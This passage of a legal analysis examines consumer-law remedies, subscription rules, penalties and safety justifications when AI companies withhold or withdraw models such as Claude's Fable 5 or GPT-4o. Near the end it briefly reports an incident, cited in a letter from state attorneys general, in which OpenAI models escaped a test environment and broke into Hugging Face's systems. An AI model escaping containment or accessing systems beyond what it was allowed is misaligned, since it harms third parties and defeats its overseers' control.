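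Anthropic could argue that the problem was minor because Fable 5 was due to leave the plans on 23 June anyway. This is reasonable for annual subscribers, who lost a tiny part of their year, but less convincing for someone who bought one month in order to use Fable 5 for two weeks. Damages for other losses, such as a missed deadline, depend on national law, which will often excuse a company that obeyed an order.

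British customers could also claim a price reduction even if the seller was not at fault. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority said that consumers should generally get refunds for services that public health restrictions prevented. The restriction here had a different reason, but customers had also paid for something the seller could not lawfully provide.

Australian law is more favourable to the supplier on this point. Under section 267 of the ACL, a customer has no remedy for a service that is unfit for its purpose if the only cause was an act of someone other than the supplier. The US government's order seems to qualify, at least for Australians, whom it directly covered. Anthropic would also have a good defence under section 36, which covers taking payment and failing to supply, because the cause was beyond its control. Its broad contractual right to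 suspend services might still be void as an unfair term, but the order would apply even if that term were struck out.

### Three ways to calculate a refund

Suppose a customer paid $200 on 9 June for a 30-day plan, mainly to use Fable 5, and had access to it for three days. Rounding in the customer's favour, Anthropic failed to supply 11 of the promised 14 days. Suppose also that the average buyer would pay $60 a month less for the same plan without Fable 5, which makes the model worth $2 a day.

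| Approach | Calculation | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| Full refund | Entire price | $200 |
| Pro rata, if the customer leaves on 12 June | 27/30 of $200 | $180 |
| Pro rata, if the customer leaves on 20 June | 19/30 of $200 | $126.67 |
| Difference in value, if the customer stays | 11 × $2 | $22 |

A full refund is hard to justify unless the customer received almost nothing or the company misled them into buying. The Australian High Court decided a similar claim in Baltic Shipping v Dillon (1993), in which a cruise ship sank on the tenth day of a 14-day voyage. The shipping line had already refunded five fourteenths of a passenger's fare. The court refused to award her the rest because she had received most of the cruise, but she kept her compensation for distress and other losses. The Claude customer got a smaller share of the promised time with the withdrawn model but still had Opus 4.8, which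 had been Anthropic's best public model a week earlier.

The pro-rata figures assume that each day of the plan is worth the same, and they give the customer a reason to leave quickly. EU law mostly removes that reason, because a customer who can end the contract recovers the price for the days when the service did not conform as well as for the days remaining. Someone who left on 20 June could therefore still claim $180.

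The value-difference approach is the most accurate for a customer who keeps the plan, but the $60 is the hardest number to establish. Anthropic could argue that it should be zero, because the plan already cost $200 before Fable 5 existed and then included the model "at no extra cost". But buyers could still have valued a model that Anthropic did not charge for separately. A customer who moved up from the $20 plan to get Fable 5, for example, spent an extra $180.

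Anthropic could also argue that restoring the model reduced the customer's loss. The customer's 30 days included the first eight days of July, when the plan offered Fable 5 at up to half the weekly limit. If half the allowance is worth half as much, those days were worth $8, and the loss falls to $14.

### If Anthropic had withdrawn the model itself

Suppose the government had sent no order, and Anthropic had instead disabled Fable 5 for everyone on the evening of 12 June because the model had failed a new safety test that day.

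Anthropic would have a much weaker excuse for not supplying Fable 5 if it had chosen to withdraw the model, however good its reasons. In Maritime National Fish v Ocean Trawlers (1935), a company that operated five trawlers obtained only three fishing licences. It assigned them to three of the boats, then argued that the lack of a licence had frustrated its contract to hire one of the others. The Privy Council, the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire, rejected the argument because the company had chosen which boats to license.

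| Question | Government order | Anthropic's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Could an American rely on more than the terms? | Perhaps, for the value of the missing days | Perhaps, for breach of the launch promise |
| Could an EU or British customer get a price reduction? | Yes | Yes, for the same amount |
| Could customers claim damages for other losses? | Probably not | Possibly, if no valid term prevents it |
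| Does Australia's exception for other people's acts apply? | Probably | No |

If Anthropic had withdrawn the model voluntarily rather than on a government's order, the refund calculation would be the same, since customers would have lost the same 11 days. In the United States, Anthropic could still rely on its terms, provided that it had tested the model honestly. In Europe, a voluntary withdrawal would mainly add the risk of damages and make the lack of notice harder to defend, because a government can make immediate compliance a legal duty, whereas a company would have to show that its own test result could not wait.

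Like a promised launch date, the unqualified promise of two weeks might have misled buyers if Anthropic knew on 9 June that a test due three days later could end access.

### The removal and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI, for example, withdrew GPT-4o by choice. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT menu that Plus subscribers used. OpenAI presented the change as a simplification and did not claim that GPT-4o was too dangerous to offer. Many subscribers objected, some because they preferred the older model's warmth. On 8 August Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that Plus users could have it back, and within a week it had returned for paying customers.

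No law stopped OpenAI from restoring GPT-4o, so it could fix the service, which is the remedy EU law puts first. A customer who lost the model for a few days in August 2025 would have had a very small claim for money. Anthropic could not restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 until the government relented, so refunds were the only remedy it could offer before then.

Altman promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed GPT-4o again. On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Those fifteen days were half the notice OpenAI promises for harmful changes in its current European terms. A subscriber who had renewed on 28 January to keep using GPT-4o would have lost it about halfway through the billing month.

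That subscriber would have a weaker claim than someone who bought Claude for Fable 5. OpenAI had newer models that did better on most tasks, so a European court would probably consider the loss minor. The subscriber's best argument would be that Altman promised customers plenty of warning before OpenAI removed GPT-4o. He made that promise after OpenAI saw in August that some customers were paying for that model in particular.

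## Subscription enforcement, who can sue and what it could cost

Subscription law governs payments that go through unless the customer stops them, such as a ChatGPT Plus renewal the day before OpenAI announced GPT-4o's retirement. It covers consent to recurring charges, disclosure of the main terms, notices before renewal and ease of cancellation. These rules don't require a company to supply a particular product, so they affect the withholding of a model only through what the company must tell customers and how easily customers can cancel.

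### The rules on renewals

The US Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act (ROSCA) of 2010 requires a company to disclose all material terms clearly before it obtains the customer's billing information, get express informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to stop the charges. The FTC adopted a more detailed "click to cancel" rule in October 2024. A federal appeals court struck it down in July 2025, days before its main provisions would have taken effect, because the FTC had skipped a required analysis of the rule's economic effects. The FTC started the process again in 2026 and is enforcing ROSCA in the meantime.

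California's automatic renewal law adds a duty more relevant to withheld models. If a material term of a subscription changes, the company must send the customer a clear notice, in a form they can keep, that describes the change and explains how to cancel.

The DMCC Act's subscription rules are not yet in force in the UK. The government had postponed them twice and expected to start them in spring 2027, but in August 2026 the Prime Minister brought the date forward to January 2027, according to TLT's *DMCC Act subscription contracts regime brought forward by the PM*. The draft guidance quoted in Subscription Compass' *UK subscription rules January 2027* applies the rules only to contracts made on or after 1 January 2027, so existing ChatGPT and Claude subscribers will not benefit unless they sign up again.

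Lewis Silkin's *Consumer Law Podcast* (2026) lists four duties under the new British rules: information before the sale, reminder notices, straightforward cancellation and extra cooling-off rights on renewal. Customers will get a reminder roughly every six months, plus an earlier one before a renewal for a year or longer. The cooling-off right is the most useful of the four to someone who has lost a model. Reed Smith's *Enforcement delay and waiver dismay* explains that a company cannot ask customers to waive this right, and that those who use it get a proportionate refund. If an annual plan renews on 1 March 2028 and the customer learns on 5 March that the company withdrew Model B in February, the customer could cancel and recover nearly the whole fee without proving that the company misled anyone.

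Since 19 June 2026, companies have had to let customers use the EU's 14-day right to withdraw through an online function, according to Mondaq's *UK subscriptions rules set to be delayed to autumn 2026*. The right usually arises once, at the start of the contract. In Sofatutor (2023), a case about an online tutoring service, the Court of Justice held that a customer whose free trial turns into a paid plan does not get a second withdrawal period if the company explained the price clearly at the outset.

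Australia has no comparable subscription statute. Jemal (2025), in *What the ACCC’s case against Microsoft tells us about the hidden dangers*, connects this gap to the growth of unethical subscription practices. The federal government announced in 2024 that it would ban unfair trading practices, including subscriptions that are hard to cancel. Until such a ban takes effect, the ACCC must rely mainly on the rules against misleading conduct.

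### Amazon Prime, Uber One and MoviePass

The largest ROSCA settlement concerned Amazon Prime. The FTC sued in 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel. On 17 September 2025 a federal judge in Seattle ruled that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking billing information before disclosing Prime's terms. Eight days later, shortly after the trial began, Amazon settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds to an estimated 35 million customers. It also had to add a clear button for declining Prime and make cancelling easier, but did not have to change what Prime includes.

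The FTC's claims against Uber are still allegations. Uber One costs $9.99 a month or $96 a year and offers discounts on rides and deliveries. The FTC's *Second Amended Complaint* (2026) puts enrolment at more than 28.7 million people by September 2024 and revenue at about $935 million over two years. According to the complaint, customers had to take at least 12 actions to cancel, and as many as 32 in the last 48 hours before billing. Uber's testing allegedly found that 85% of paying customers who wanted to cancel would not have kept the plan for $1.

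In April 2026 a federal judge in California dismissed part of the case and let most of the challenged claims continue. The order, as published by the law firm Venable, is useful for AI companies because it deals with advertised benefits as well as cancellation:

- The judge dismissed the claim about "$0 delivery fees" on "eligible" orders, because no reasonable consumer would think that every order was eligible. He added that the promise would be deceptive if no orders qualified.
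- He kept the claim about saving $25 a month, because customers might assume that Uber had already subtracted the price of the plan.
- He let the states and the FTC argue that the same savings claim also broke ROSCA, as a failure to disclose the plan's true benefits.

By the same reasoning, the phrase "access to eligible models" would give a subscriber notice that the plan excludes some models, though it would be a poor explanation of which ones. If a plan's savings are a material term under ROSCA, the models in an AI plan almost certainly are too.

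The FTC's smaller settlement with MoviePass is closer to a case of withholding. MoviePass promised subscribers a cinema film every day for $9.95 a month. In 2021 the FTC alleged that the company had deliberately stopped frequent users from getting what they paid for, partly by cancelling the passwords of 75,000 subscribers on the pretext of suspected fraud. The FTC argued that ROSCA required MoviePass to disclose these obstacles before taking payment details. An AI company could face the same charge if it sold a plan that included Model B but used a hidden filter to keep its heaviest users from reaching it. The theory is not well tested, though. MoviePass was bankrupt and settled without paying, and one of the four commissioners voted against the case because he thought it applied ROSCA too broadly.

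### Microsoft's unmentioned cheaper plan

The ACCC's case against Microsoft, which began in October 2025, is the most instructive one about changing the AI in a subscription. Microsoft had added its AI assistant, Copilot, to the Personal and Family plans of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word and Excel, and raised the annual price from A$109 to A$159 for Personal and from A$139 to A$179 for Family. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians over Microsoft 365*, Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers with automatic renewal that they could accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel.

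Microsoft also offered "Classic" plans, which kept the old features and price without Copilot, but its blog post and two emails to subscribers did not mention them. Subscribers learned of these plans only after clicking "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. The ACCC found this out through customers' reports and Reddit discussions.

Microsoft has apologised, admitting in a statement quoted in Cyber Daily's *We're sorry* that "We fell short of our standards here". It offered refunds of the price difference to eligible subscribers who switched to a Classic plan by the end of 2025, but it is still contesting the case. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), by the Australian law firm Maddocks, describes Microsoft's two main arguments. The first is that constant innovation is "the essence of a subscription software model", so subscribers already expected changes like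 Copilot. The second is that the Classic plan is a static, temporary retention offer, which Microsoft was entitled to show only to people who were leaving.

Maddocks doubts that either argument will succeed, because the emails presented customers with a choice but left out the cheapest option. That seems right, since a subscriber can accept that software changes and still want to know that the old price is available. But the court has not yet ruled, and Microsoft can point to a support article and blog post from January 2025 that mentioned the Classic plans.

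Regulators in Italy and the UK are also investigating the same renewals. The Italian Competition Authority opened an investigation in June 2026, saying it was concerned that Microsoft had given customers the information in a fragmented way. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) followed on 27 July. The CMA plans to gather evidence until December and stresses that it has made no finding (*Microsoft*, 2026).

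### Renewing a plan after its main model has gone

An AI company that withdraws a model without lowering its price creates much the same problem for customers as Microsoft did when it added AI and charged more. Suppose a company sells a $20 plan with Model A and a $200 plan that adds only Model B. On 3 May it withdraws Model B because of a safety flaw, with no date for its return. On 8 May it emails a subscriber, "Your $200 plan renews on 10 May. Cancel any time." The subscriber, who hasn't used the service since April, lets the payment go through.

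The email is true, but the subscriber has paid $200 for something the company also sells for $20. In Australia this looks like a stronger case than the one against Microsoft, whose customers received a new product for the extra money. The Belong ruling also supports the subscriber's case, since Telstra's ordinary bills implied that the service had not changed. In the EU and the UK, deciding to keep a subscription counts as a transactional decision, so not mentioning the loss of Model B could be a misleading omission. In California the company would probably have to send a notice of material change.

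ROSCA fits this customer less well. It requires disclosure before the company obtains billing information, and this company obtained it when Model B was still available. The judge in the Uber case did not hold that each renewal requires a new disclosure. He quoted an earlier ruling that "the relevant time for consumer action" is the time of renewal, but he was deciding whether the statute covers automatically renewing plans. The FTC would do better to rely on its general power over deceptive practices. For anyone who joins on 4 May, ROSCA applies directly, and a checkout page that still lists Model B violates it.

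To renew the plan safely on 10 May, the company would need to tell subscribers that Model B is offline, that the $20 plan now includes the same models, and how to switch or leave. It would not have to describe the safety flaw or bring Model B back.

### Who can bring a case

Regulators have the easiest task because they generally don't have to show that any particular customer lost money, and they aren't bound by customers' arbitration agreements. State attorneys general can also enforce ROSCA on behalf of their residents. Twenty-one states and the District of Columbia have joined the FTC's case against Uber, with the district attorney of Alameda County acting for California. An AI company on good terms with the federal government can therefore still be sued by a state such as California or New York.

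In the EU, consumer associations do much of the enforcement. They brought the actions against Amazon over advertising on Prime Video, and since 2023 an EU directive has required every member state to let approved bodies seek injunctions and compensation for groups of consumers. The UK has no equivalent. Its opt-out class actions, which cover everyone affected unless they object, are limited to competition law, so a British subscriber with a small loss depends heavily on the CMA.

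Class actions are the usual way for consumers to sue in the United States and Australia, and they often run alongside a regulator's case. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Woolworths Group Ltd* (2026), for example, the Federal Court of Australia decided the ACCC's case over misleading supermarket discounts on 4 December together with a class action brought by a shopper, Robbie Whittome. Whittome could rely on a finding of liability from litigation that the ACCC had helped to fund.

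### Arbitration, proof of loss and business use

An American subscriber's first obstacle may be the terms of service. In AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion (2011), the US Supreme Court held that companies can require consumers to settle disputes by individual arbitration, even where state law would have protected their right to join a class action. The main AI companies differ on whether to use this power:

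- **OpenAI**'s terms outside Europe require arbitration and waive class actions. Customers can opt out within 30 days of opening an account, and small claims courts remain available.
- **Anthropic**'s general consumer terms contain no arbitration clause and send disputes to the courts of San Francisco.
- **Google**'s general terms for the United States also leave disputes to the courts, in its case those of Santa Clara County.

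Karl Kahn could bring a proposed class action over Claude's usage limits, while a ChatGPT subscriber with the same complaint would usually have to pursue a few hundred dollars individually, which few would bother to do. OpenAI is therefore better protected than Anthropic against subscribers' claims, regardless of what either company promises on its sales pages.

Arbitration clauses give companies only limited protection, because lawyers can file thousands of individual arbitrations at once and the company normally pays most of the fees. Amazon dropped its arbitration clause in 2021 after receiving about 75,000 demands over recordings made by its Alexa devices. OpenAI tries to avoid this problem with terms that group similar claims into batches. In McGill v. Citibank (2017), the California Supreme Court also refused to enforce a clause that stopped a customer from seeking, in any forum, an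 order to protect the public from false advertising.

Arbitration clauses and class action waivers are much weaker abroad. British law treats an arbitration clause as automatically unfair to a consumer whose claim is for £5,000 or less. In Karpik v Carnival (2023), Australia's High Court held that a class action waiver in the cruise company's American terms, under which a Canadian passenger had booked, was unfair and therefore void. OpenAI applies its general terms to Australians, so its waiver could well fail there.

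Subscribers who reach a court still have to prove their loss. A customer who never tried to use Model B may have lost nothing, and one who joined before the company advertised it cannot have relied on the advertisement. These differences also make it harder for subscribers to sue as a group, and an appeals court undid a class action by Tesla customers over similar differences. Kahn lost his CLRA claim because of business use, which would also rule out claims by many of the people who care most about a frontier model.

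### Maximum penalties

| Jurisdiction | Maximum penalty | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| United States (FTC) | $53,088 per violation of ROSCA, at the rate set in 2025 | A first deceptive advertisement usually carries no civil penalty |
| California | $2,500 per violation under the UCL, and the same again under the FAL | Only public prosecutors can seek it |
| European Union | At least 4% of turnover in the countries affected | Applies to cross-border cases that national authorities handle jointly |
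| United Kingdom | 10% of worldwide turnover | The CMA can impose it without going to court, but the company can appeal |
| Australia | The greater of A$50 million and three times the benefit, or of A$50 million and 30% of turnover during the breach if the benefit is unknown | Applies to each breach, at the court's discretion |

*UK DMCC subscription rules* (Miftaraj, 2026) gives the British figure, and the ACCC published the Australian formula when it sued Microsoft.

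The American row shows why the FTC favors ROSCA. In AMG Capital Management v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court took away the agency's quickest way to get refunds for ordinary deception, but ROSCA still allows both refunds and penalties. A misleading sentence about Model B could therefore cost a company much more in an FTC case if it appeared on a subscription's checkout page than if it appeared in a blog post.

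Actual penalties are usually far below the maximum. A rough estimate of Microsoft's possible penalty in Australia shows how the formula works. If all 2.7 million subscribers paid the higher annual price once, they paid A$108 million to A$135 million extra, depending on how many had each plan. Three times that is A$324 million to A$405 million. The true benefit would be smaller, because some customers wanted Copilot. Penalties on that scale are conceivable, since Fels (2026), in *Woolworths misled shoppers. Hundreds of millions in fines could be next*, expects the courts to set penalties for Woolworths and its rival Coles in 2027.

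### What a missing model might cost

How much could an AI company owe for promising a model and then holding it back? Suppose that:

- one million people each pay $30 a month for a plan
- the sales page lists Model B for three months while the company withholds it on safety grounds
- 200,000 subscribers joined or stayed because of Model B
- the plan is worth $20 a month without it.

The estimates below use either the customers' loss or the amount per customer in an earlier settlement.

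| Basis | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Overpayment by misled subscribers | 200,000 × 3 × $10 | $6 million |
| Full refund for misled subscribers | 200,000 × 3 × $30 | $18 million |
| Overpayment by all subscribers | 1,000,000 × 3 × $10 | $30 million |
| Apple's Siri settlement, about $7 per phone | 1,000,000 × $7 | $7 million |
| AT&T's data settlement, about $17 per customer | 1,000,000 × $17 | $17 million |
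| Amazon's Prime settlement, about $71 per customer | 1,000,000 × $71 | $71 million |

A figure between $6 million and $30 million seems most realistic. American plaintiffs would argue for $30 million, on the theory that the false promise let the company charge everyone more. The Amazon figure is too high for this case, because the FTC accused Amazon of charging people who had never agreed to subscribe.

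Penalties could change the total considerably, but they are hard to predict because courts don't simply multiply a fixed sum by the number of customers. The theoretical maximum under ROSCA is $10.6 billion ($53,088 for each of the 200,000 misled subscribers), which no court would impose for this. Australian cases better show how much penalties vary. Telstra's penalty over Belong came to about A$2,000 per affected customer, while the three companies in the 2022 broadband case paid about A$280 per affected customer.

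Correcting the sales page would be much cheaper. Assume that 100,000 people join each month and that an accurate page deters 4% of them, who would each have stayed for six months. The company loses 4,000 subscriptions worth $180 each, or $720,000 for each month the accurate page is up. Leaving the page unchanged adds $2 million a month to what misled subscribers have overpaid.

A cynical company might still leave the page uncorrected. If it thought it had a one-in-four chance of having to pay, its expected compensation bill would be $500,000 a month, which is less than the sales it would lose by correcting the page. A penalty of three times the overpayment, on top of compensation, would raise the expected cost to $2 million a month. Compensation alone may be too weak to keep sales pages accurate, which is a good reason to let regulators impose fines.

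Refunds cost more than an edit but are still affordable. Crediting every subscriber $10 for each of the three months would cost $30 million. If the company instead emailed subscribers to offer the credit on request, most might ignore the email. If 5% asked for the credit, the company would pay $1.5 million. The cheaper offer would leave most of the misled subscribers uncompensated, so it would do less to discourage a lawsuit.

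None of these sums gives the company much reason to release Model B. A release would stop the overpayment from growing, but so would editing the page, and neither would cancel the claims for the past three months. The company's legal bill is limited, and a release would risk whatever harm Model B might do. Competition is a stronger pressure. If 10% of subscribers left for a rival with a better model, the company would lose $3 million a month, and editing the page would not bring them back.

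Long prepaid plans are the exception, because what the company owes can depend on the safety decision itself. Suppose 300,000 customers in the EU each paid $300 for a year, and the company withdraws Model B after three months. If half of them use their right to leave, the company owes 150,000 refunds of $225, almost $34 million, even if its sales page was accurate. A company with billions in revenue could absorb that, but a smaller one might be tempted to keep a model it doubts is safe running for a few more weeks. It could avoid this by selling monthly plans until it knows the model better.

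## Whether a safety reason changes the legal answer

The rules on advertising and on what a buyer must receive mostly apply regardless of why a company withheld a model, because a subscriber who loses Model B loses the same amount of money whether the company removed it to prevent cyberattacks or to save on servers. The company's reasons matter when a court decides whether the company had the right to make the change, whether a practice does more harm than good, or how large a penalty should be.

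### Where the reason matters

| Question | Does a genuine safety reason help? | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Did the advertisement mislead? | No | FTC deception policy; ACL section 18; Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, articles 6 and 7; DMCC Act, sections 226 and 227 |
| Did the plan match its description? | No | Digital Content Directive, article 7; UK Consumer Rights Act |
| Could the company change the plan? | Yes, if the contract gives the reason | Digital Content Directive, article 19 |
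| Is the variation clause fair? | Yes, if the clause is no wider than the safety need | ACL section 24; Unfair Contract Terms Directive |
| Did the company use its discretion honestly? | Yes | Implied covenant of good faith in American contract law |
| Was the practice unfair under the FTC Act? | Yes, as a benefit to weigh against the harm | FTC Act, section 5(n) |
| How large should the penalty be? | Usually | Penalty provisions of each statute |

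An excellent safety reason for withdrawing Model B doesn't excuse leaving it on the sales page. Similarly, a restaurant that rightly stops serving oysters after a poisoning scare can't leave them on the menu and charge for them.

In July 2026, the FTC applied this reasoning to hidden changes in AI answers. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) warns that a company may deceive consumers if it steers its system against their reasonable expectations, even to comply with a state law. The proposal covers steering towards undisclosed ideological aims, whatever the motive (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). A company can avoid liability by disclosing what it does, but a line in the terms of service wouldn't be enough.

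A filter that secretly weakens answers about hacking has no obvious ideological aim, so the proposal may not cover it. The FTC's argument would still apply, because the agency assumes that customers expect the best answer a company's technology and resources allow, and that they accept more than 90% of answers without checking them. The digital rights group EFF (2026) objected that language models are not objective representations of truth and that the First Amendment protects companies' choices about output. That objection is weaker when a company advertises Model B by name and secretly supplies something worse, because the advertisement created the customer's expectation.

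A safety reason matters more under the FTC's separate power over unfair practices, because the agency must weigh consumers' injury against benefits to consumers or competition, and fewer cyberattacks would count as a benefit. The FTC may also treat established public policy, such as California's frontier AI law, as evidence, but not as the main basis for its decision.

But the benefit has to come from the practice that caused the injury. In Orkin v. FTC (1988), a pest control company had promised more than 200,000 customers a fixed annual fee and then raised it. An appeals court upheld the FTC's finding of unfairness, noting that customers got no better service for the extra money. An AI company may prevent attacks by withholding Model B, but keeping the part of the fee that customers paid for Model B doesn't help prevent them.

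A good motive can also reduce a penalty. When California courts set a fine for false advertising under Business and Professions Code section 17536, they weigh the circumstances, including wilfulness. US federal courts consider a company's culpability, and Australian courts ask whether the breach was deliberate. A company that hides a safety filter can't expect much leniency, because it hid the filter deliberately.

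### Why Anthropic restricted Mythos

Most of these rules help a company only if its stated reason is the real one. Soon after the April 2026 announcement of Claude Mythos Preview, sceptics doubted Anthropic's reason for restricting the model. In Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson suggested two other motives. The first was that Anthropic was already short of computing power, and subscribers on flat fees would have made the shortage worse. The second was that the restriction protected Anthropic's prices by preventing rivals from training cheaper models on the model's answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic had accused three Chinese laboratories of distillation through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

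OpenAI repeated the charge to its investors, citing Thompson. Ghaffary's *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* reports that OpenAI put its 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4 gigawatts. As a competitor raising money, OpenAI has an obvious interest in that comparison. When asked for comment, Anthropic pointed to an earlier statement about its deal with Google and Broadcom for more capacity.

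The best evidence came from a draft blog post about Mythos that Anthropic had accidentally published. According to The Information's *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch*, Anthropic wrote in the draft that the model was "very expensive" to serve and needed to become "much more efficient before any general release".

Other critics looked at what Anthropic stood to gain. Nolan (2026) suggested in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that holding the model back could benefit a company reportedly preparing to sell shares. Marcus noted in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the warnings, and that two months later the company added some guardrails and put the model on sale. Willison criticized Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research, accusing Anthropic of slowing down work that might conflict with its own goals.

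*Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic maintained it had restricted Mythos purely for safety. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February but waited until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were in place. He added, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

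Anthropic's behaviour fits both explanations, safety and a shortage of capacity, and most likely both were real. It charged $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview and $50 for Fable 5, as one would expect if it had made the model cheaper to run, though price is a poor guide to cost. But it launched Fable 5 while openly doubting that it had enough capacity, so a shortage alone did not stop it from releasing a model. Thompson supported using Mythos to fix software flaws before attackers found them, and in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* he later called the company's actions "quite understandable".

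### When the explanation is misleading

Suppose a company announces, "We withheld Model B for safety reasons", when it was also short of servers. Whether that statement is true depends on what the company would have done if it had faced only the safety problem or only the server shortage.

| If it had had unlimited servers | If the model had been harmless | "We withheld Model B for safety reasons" |
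|---|---|---|
| It would still have withheld Model B | It would have released Model B | True |
| It would still have withheld Model B | It would still have withheld Model B | True but incomplete |
| It would have released Model B | It would have released Model B | Half true, because neither problem was enough alone |
| It would have released Model B | It would still have withheld Model B | False |

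Adding "purely" to the statement in the second row would make it false. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview was worded more carefully, attributing the decision largely to cybersecurity.

A false reason is legally deceptive only if it matters to customers. Many subscribers wouldn't care whether danger or a server shortage kept Model B from them, since they can't use it either way. But one subscriber might keep paying $200 a month because the explanation suggested that Model B would arrive as soon as the safeguards were ready. Another might have chosen the company because it seemed unusually careful. The FTC presumes that claims about safety are material, which would help a regulator more than a private plaintiff who had to prove reliance.

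The company would gain little legally by falsely citing safety. Under the Digital Content Directive, a growing number of users can be a valid reason for changing a service, if the contract says so. Australian courts might also accept a capacity shortage as a legitimate interest. A false safety explanation could be a misleading claim about a decision that the company could have defended honestly. In the United States, it could also be evidence that the company used its discretion in bad faith.

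California's frontier AI law, usually called SB 53, bans materially false or misleading statements about "catastrophic risk" from a company's frontier models or about how the company manages that risk. The term covers, for example, a foreseeable risk that a model will help someone make a biological weapon and so contribute to an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage. A company that invented such a risk to hide a server shortage would break the law.

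Unlike the general ban on misleading advertising, the SB 53 rule exempts false statements that a company made honestly and on reasonable grounds (California Business and Professions Code section 22757.12). A company that overestimated a danger after a sensible test would not be liable under that rule.

### Records that would show the motive

Outsiders can rarely establish a company's motive from its announcements, but a regulator can demand internal records. A letter from fifteen state attorneys general to OpenAI shows how broad such a demand might be. They wrote in August 2026 about an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. In the letter, published by Iowa Attorney General (2026), they cited possible breaches of consumer protection law and asked OpenAI to preserve everything about the unreleased model involved,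 its internal reviews, its public statements and any staff complaints about safeguards.

In a dispute over why a company withheld a model, the most useful records would be:

- test results from before the decision, and any the company received afterwards
- messages and minutes of the people who decided
- forecasts of the servers and money that a general release would have needed
- earlier drafts of the announcement, especially any that gave a different reason
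- the decision that finally allowed a release, with the change that made it possible.

The last would be especially informative about Mythos. Amodei's account would look right if managers approved Fable 5 the week the safeguards passed their tests, but not if the safeguards had been ready since April and the company was waiting for chips.

SB 53 requires large developers to preserve some of this evidence. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It may redact them to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted version for five years.

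### Laws that favour withholding

SB 53 requires companies with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how they review risks and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model. A company that releases a model its framework rules out breaks the law. California Business and Professions Code section 22757.15 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and only the state's Attorney General can seek it.

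Because each company writes its own framework, much depends on the wording. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required for models with high cyber risk. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was "ambiguous".

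New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the release of any frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to California's law, so the Act now relies mainly on published frameworks. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

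The EU can intervene more directly, because since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to make a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model that poses a serious systemic risk, and to fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers must also assess and reduce such risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that they can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework. A Commission order, like the American order against Fable 5, would be the reason a model was withdrawn, but it would not cancel European customers' right to a price reduction.

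Product liability also makes releasing a model riskier. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems that run on the provider's computers, and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the company was careless. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. Victims don't need to be customers, and the company can't exclude its liability by contract.

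It is less clear whether a chatbot's bad advice makes the software defective. In Krone (2021), a newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who did so was hurt. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. An AI company could argue that its chatbot also supplies information, but this argument is weaker for a model that acts on its own, such as an agent that deletes someone's family photos.

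The Australian Consumer Law guarantees consumers goods of acceptable quality, which includes safety. The guarantee covers downloaded programs but probably not online chatbots. British law is simpler for digital content because satisfactory quality can include safety wherever the program runs. Supplying Model B could therefore itself give a customer a claim.

American plaintiffs are already suing AI companies over released chatbots. In Raine v. OpenAI, the parents of a 16-year-old who killed himself allege that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o's safety tests to launch before a competitor. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman, accusing them of releasing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The claims include deceptive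 practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and the state wants up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's (2026) description of the complaint. No court has ruled on whether the allegations are true.

A company deciding whether to release a model must therefore weigh a fairly predictable refund bill against harm it can't easily predict. Keeping the model internal doesn't entirely remove the risk of harm, since one of the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems was unreleased.

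### When the release is the misleading act

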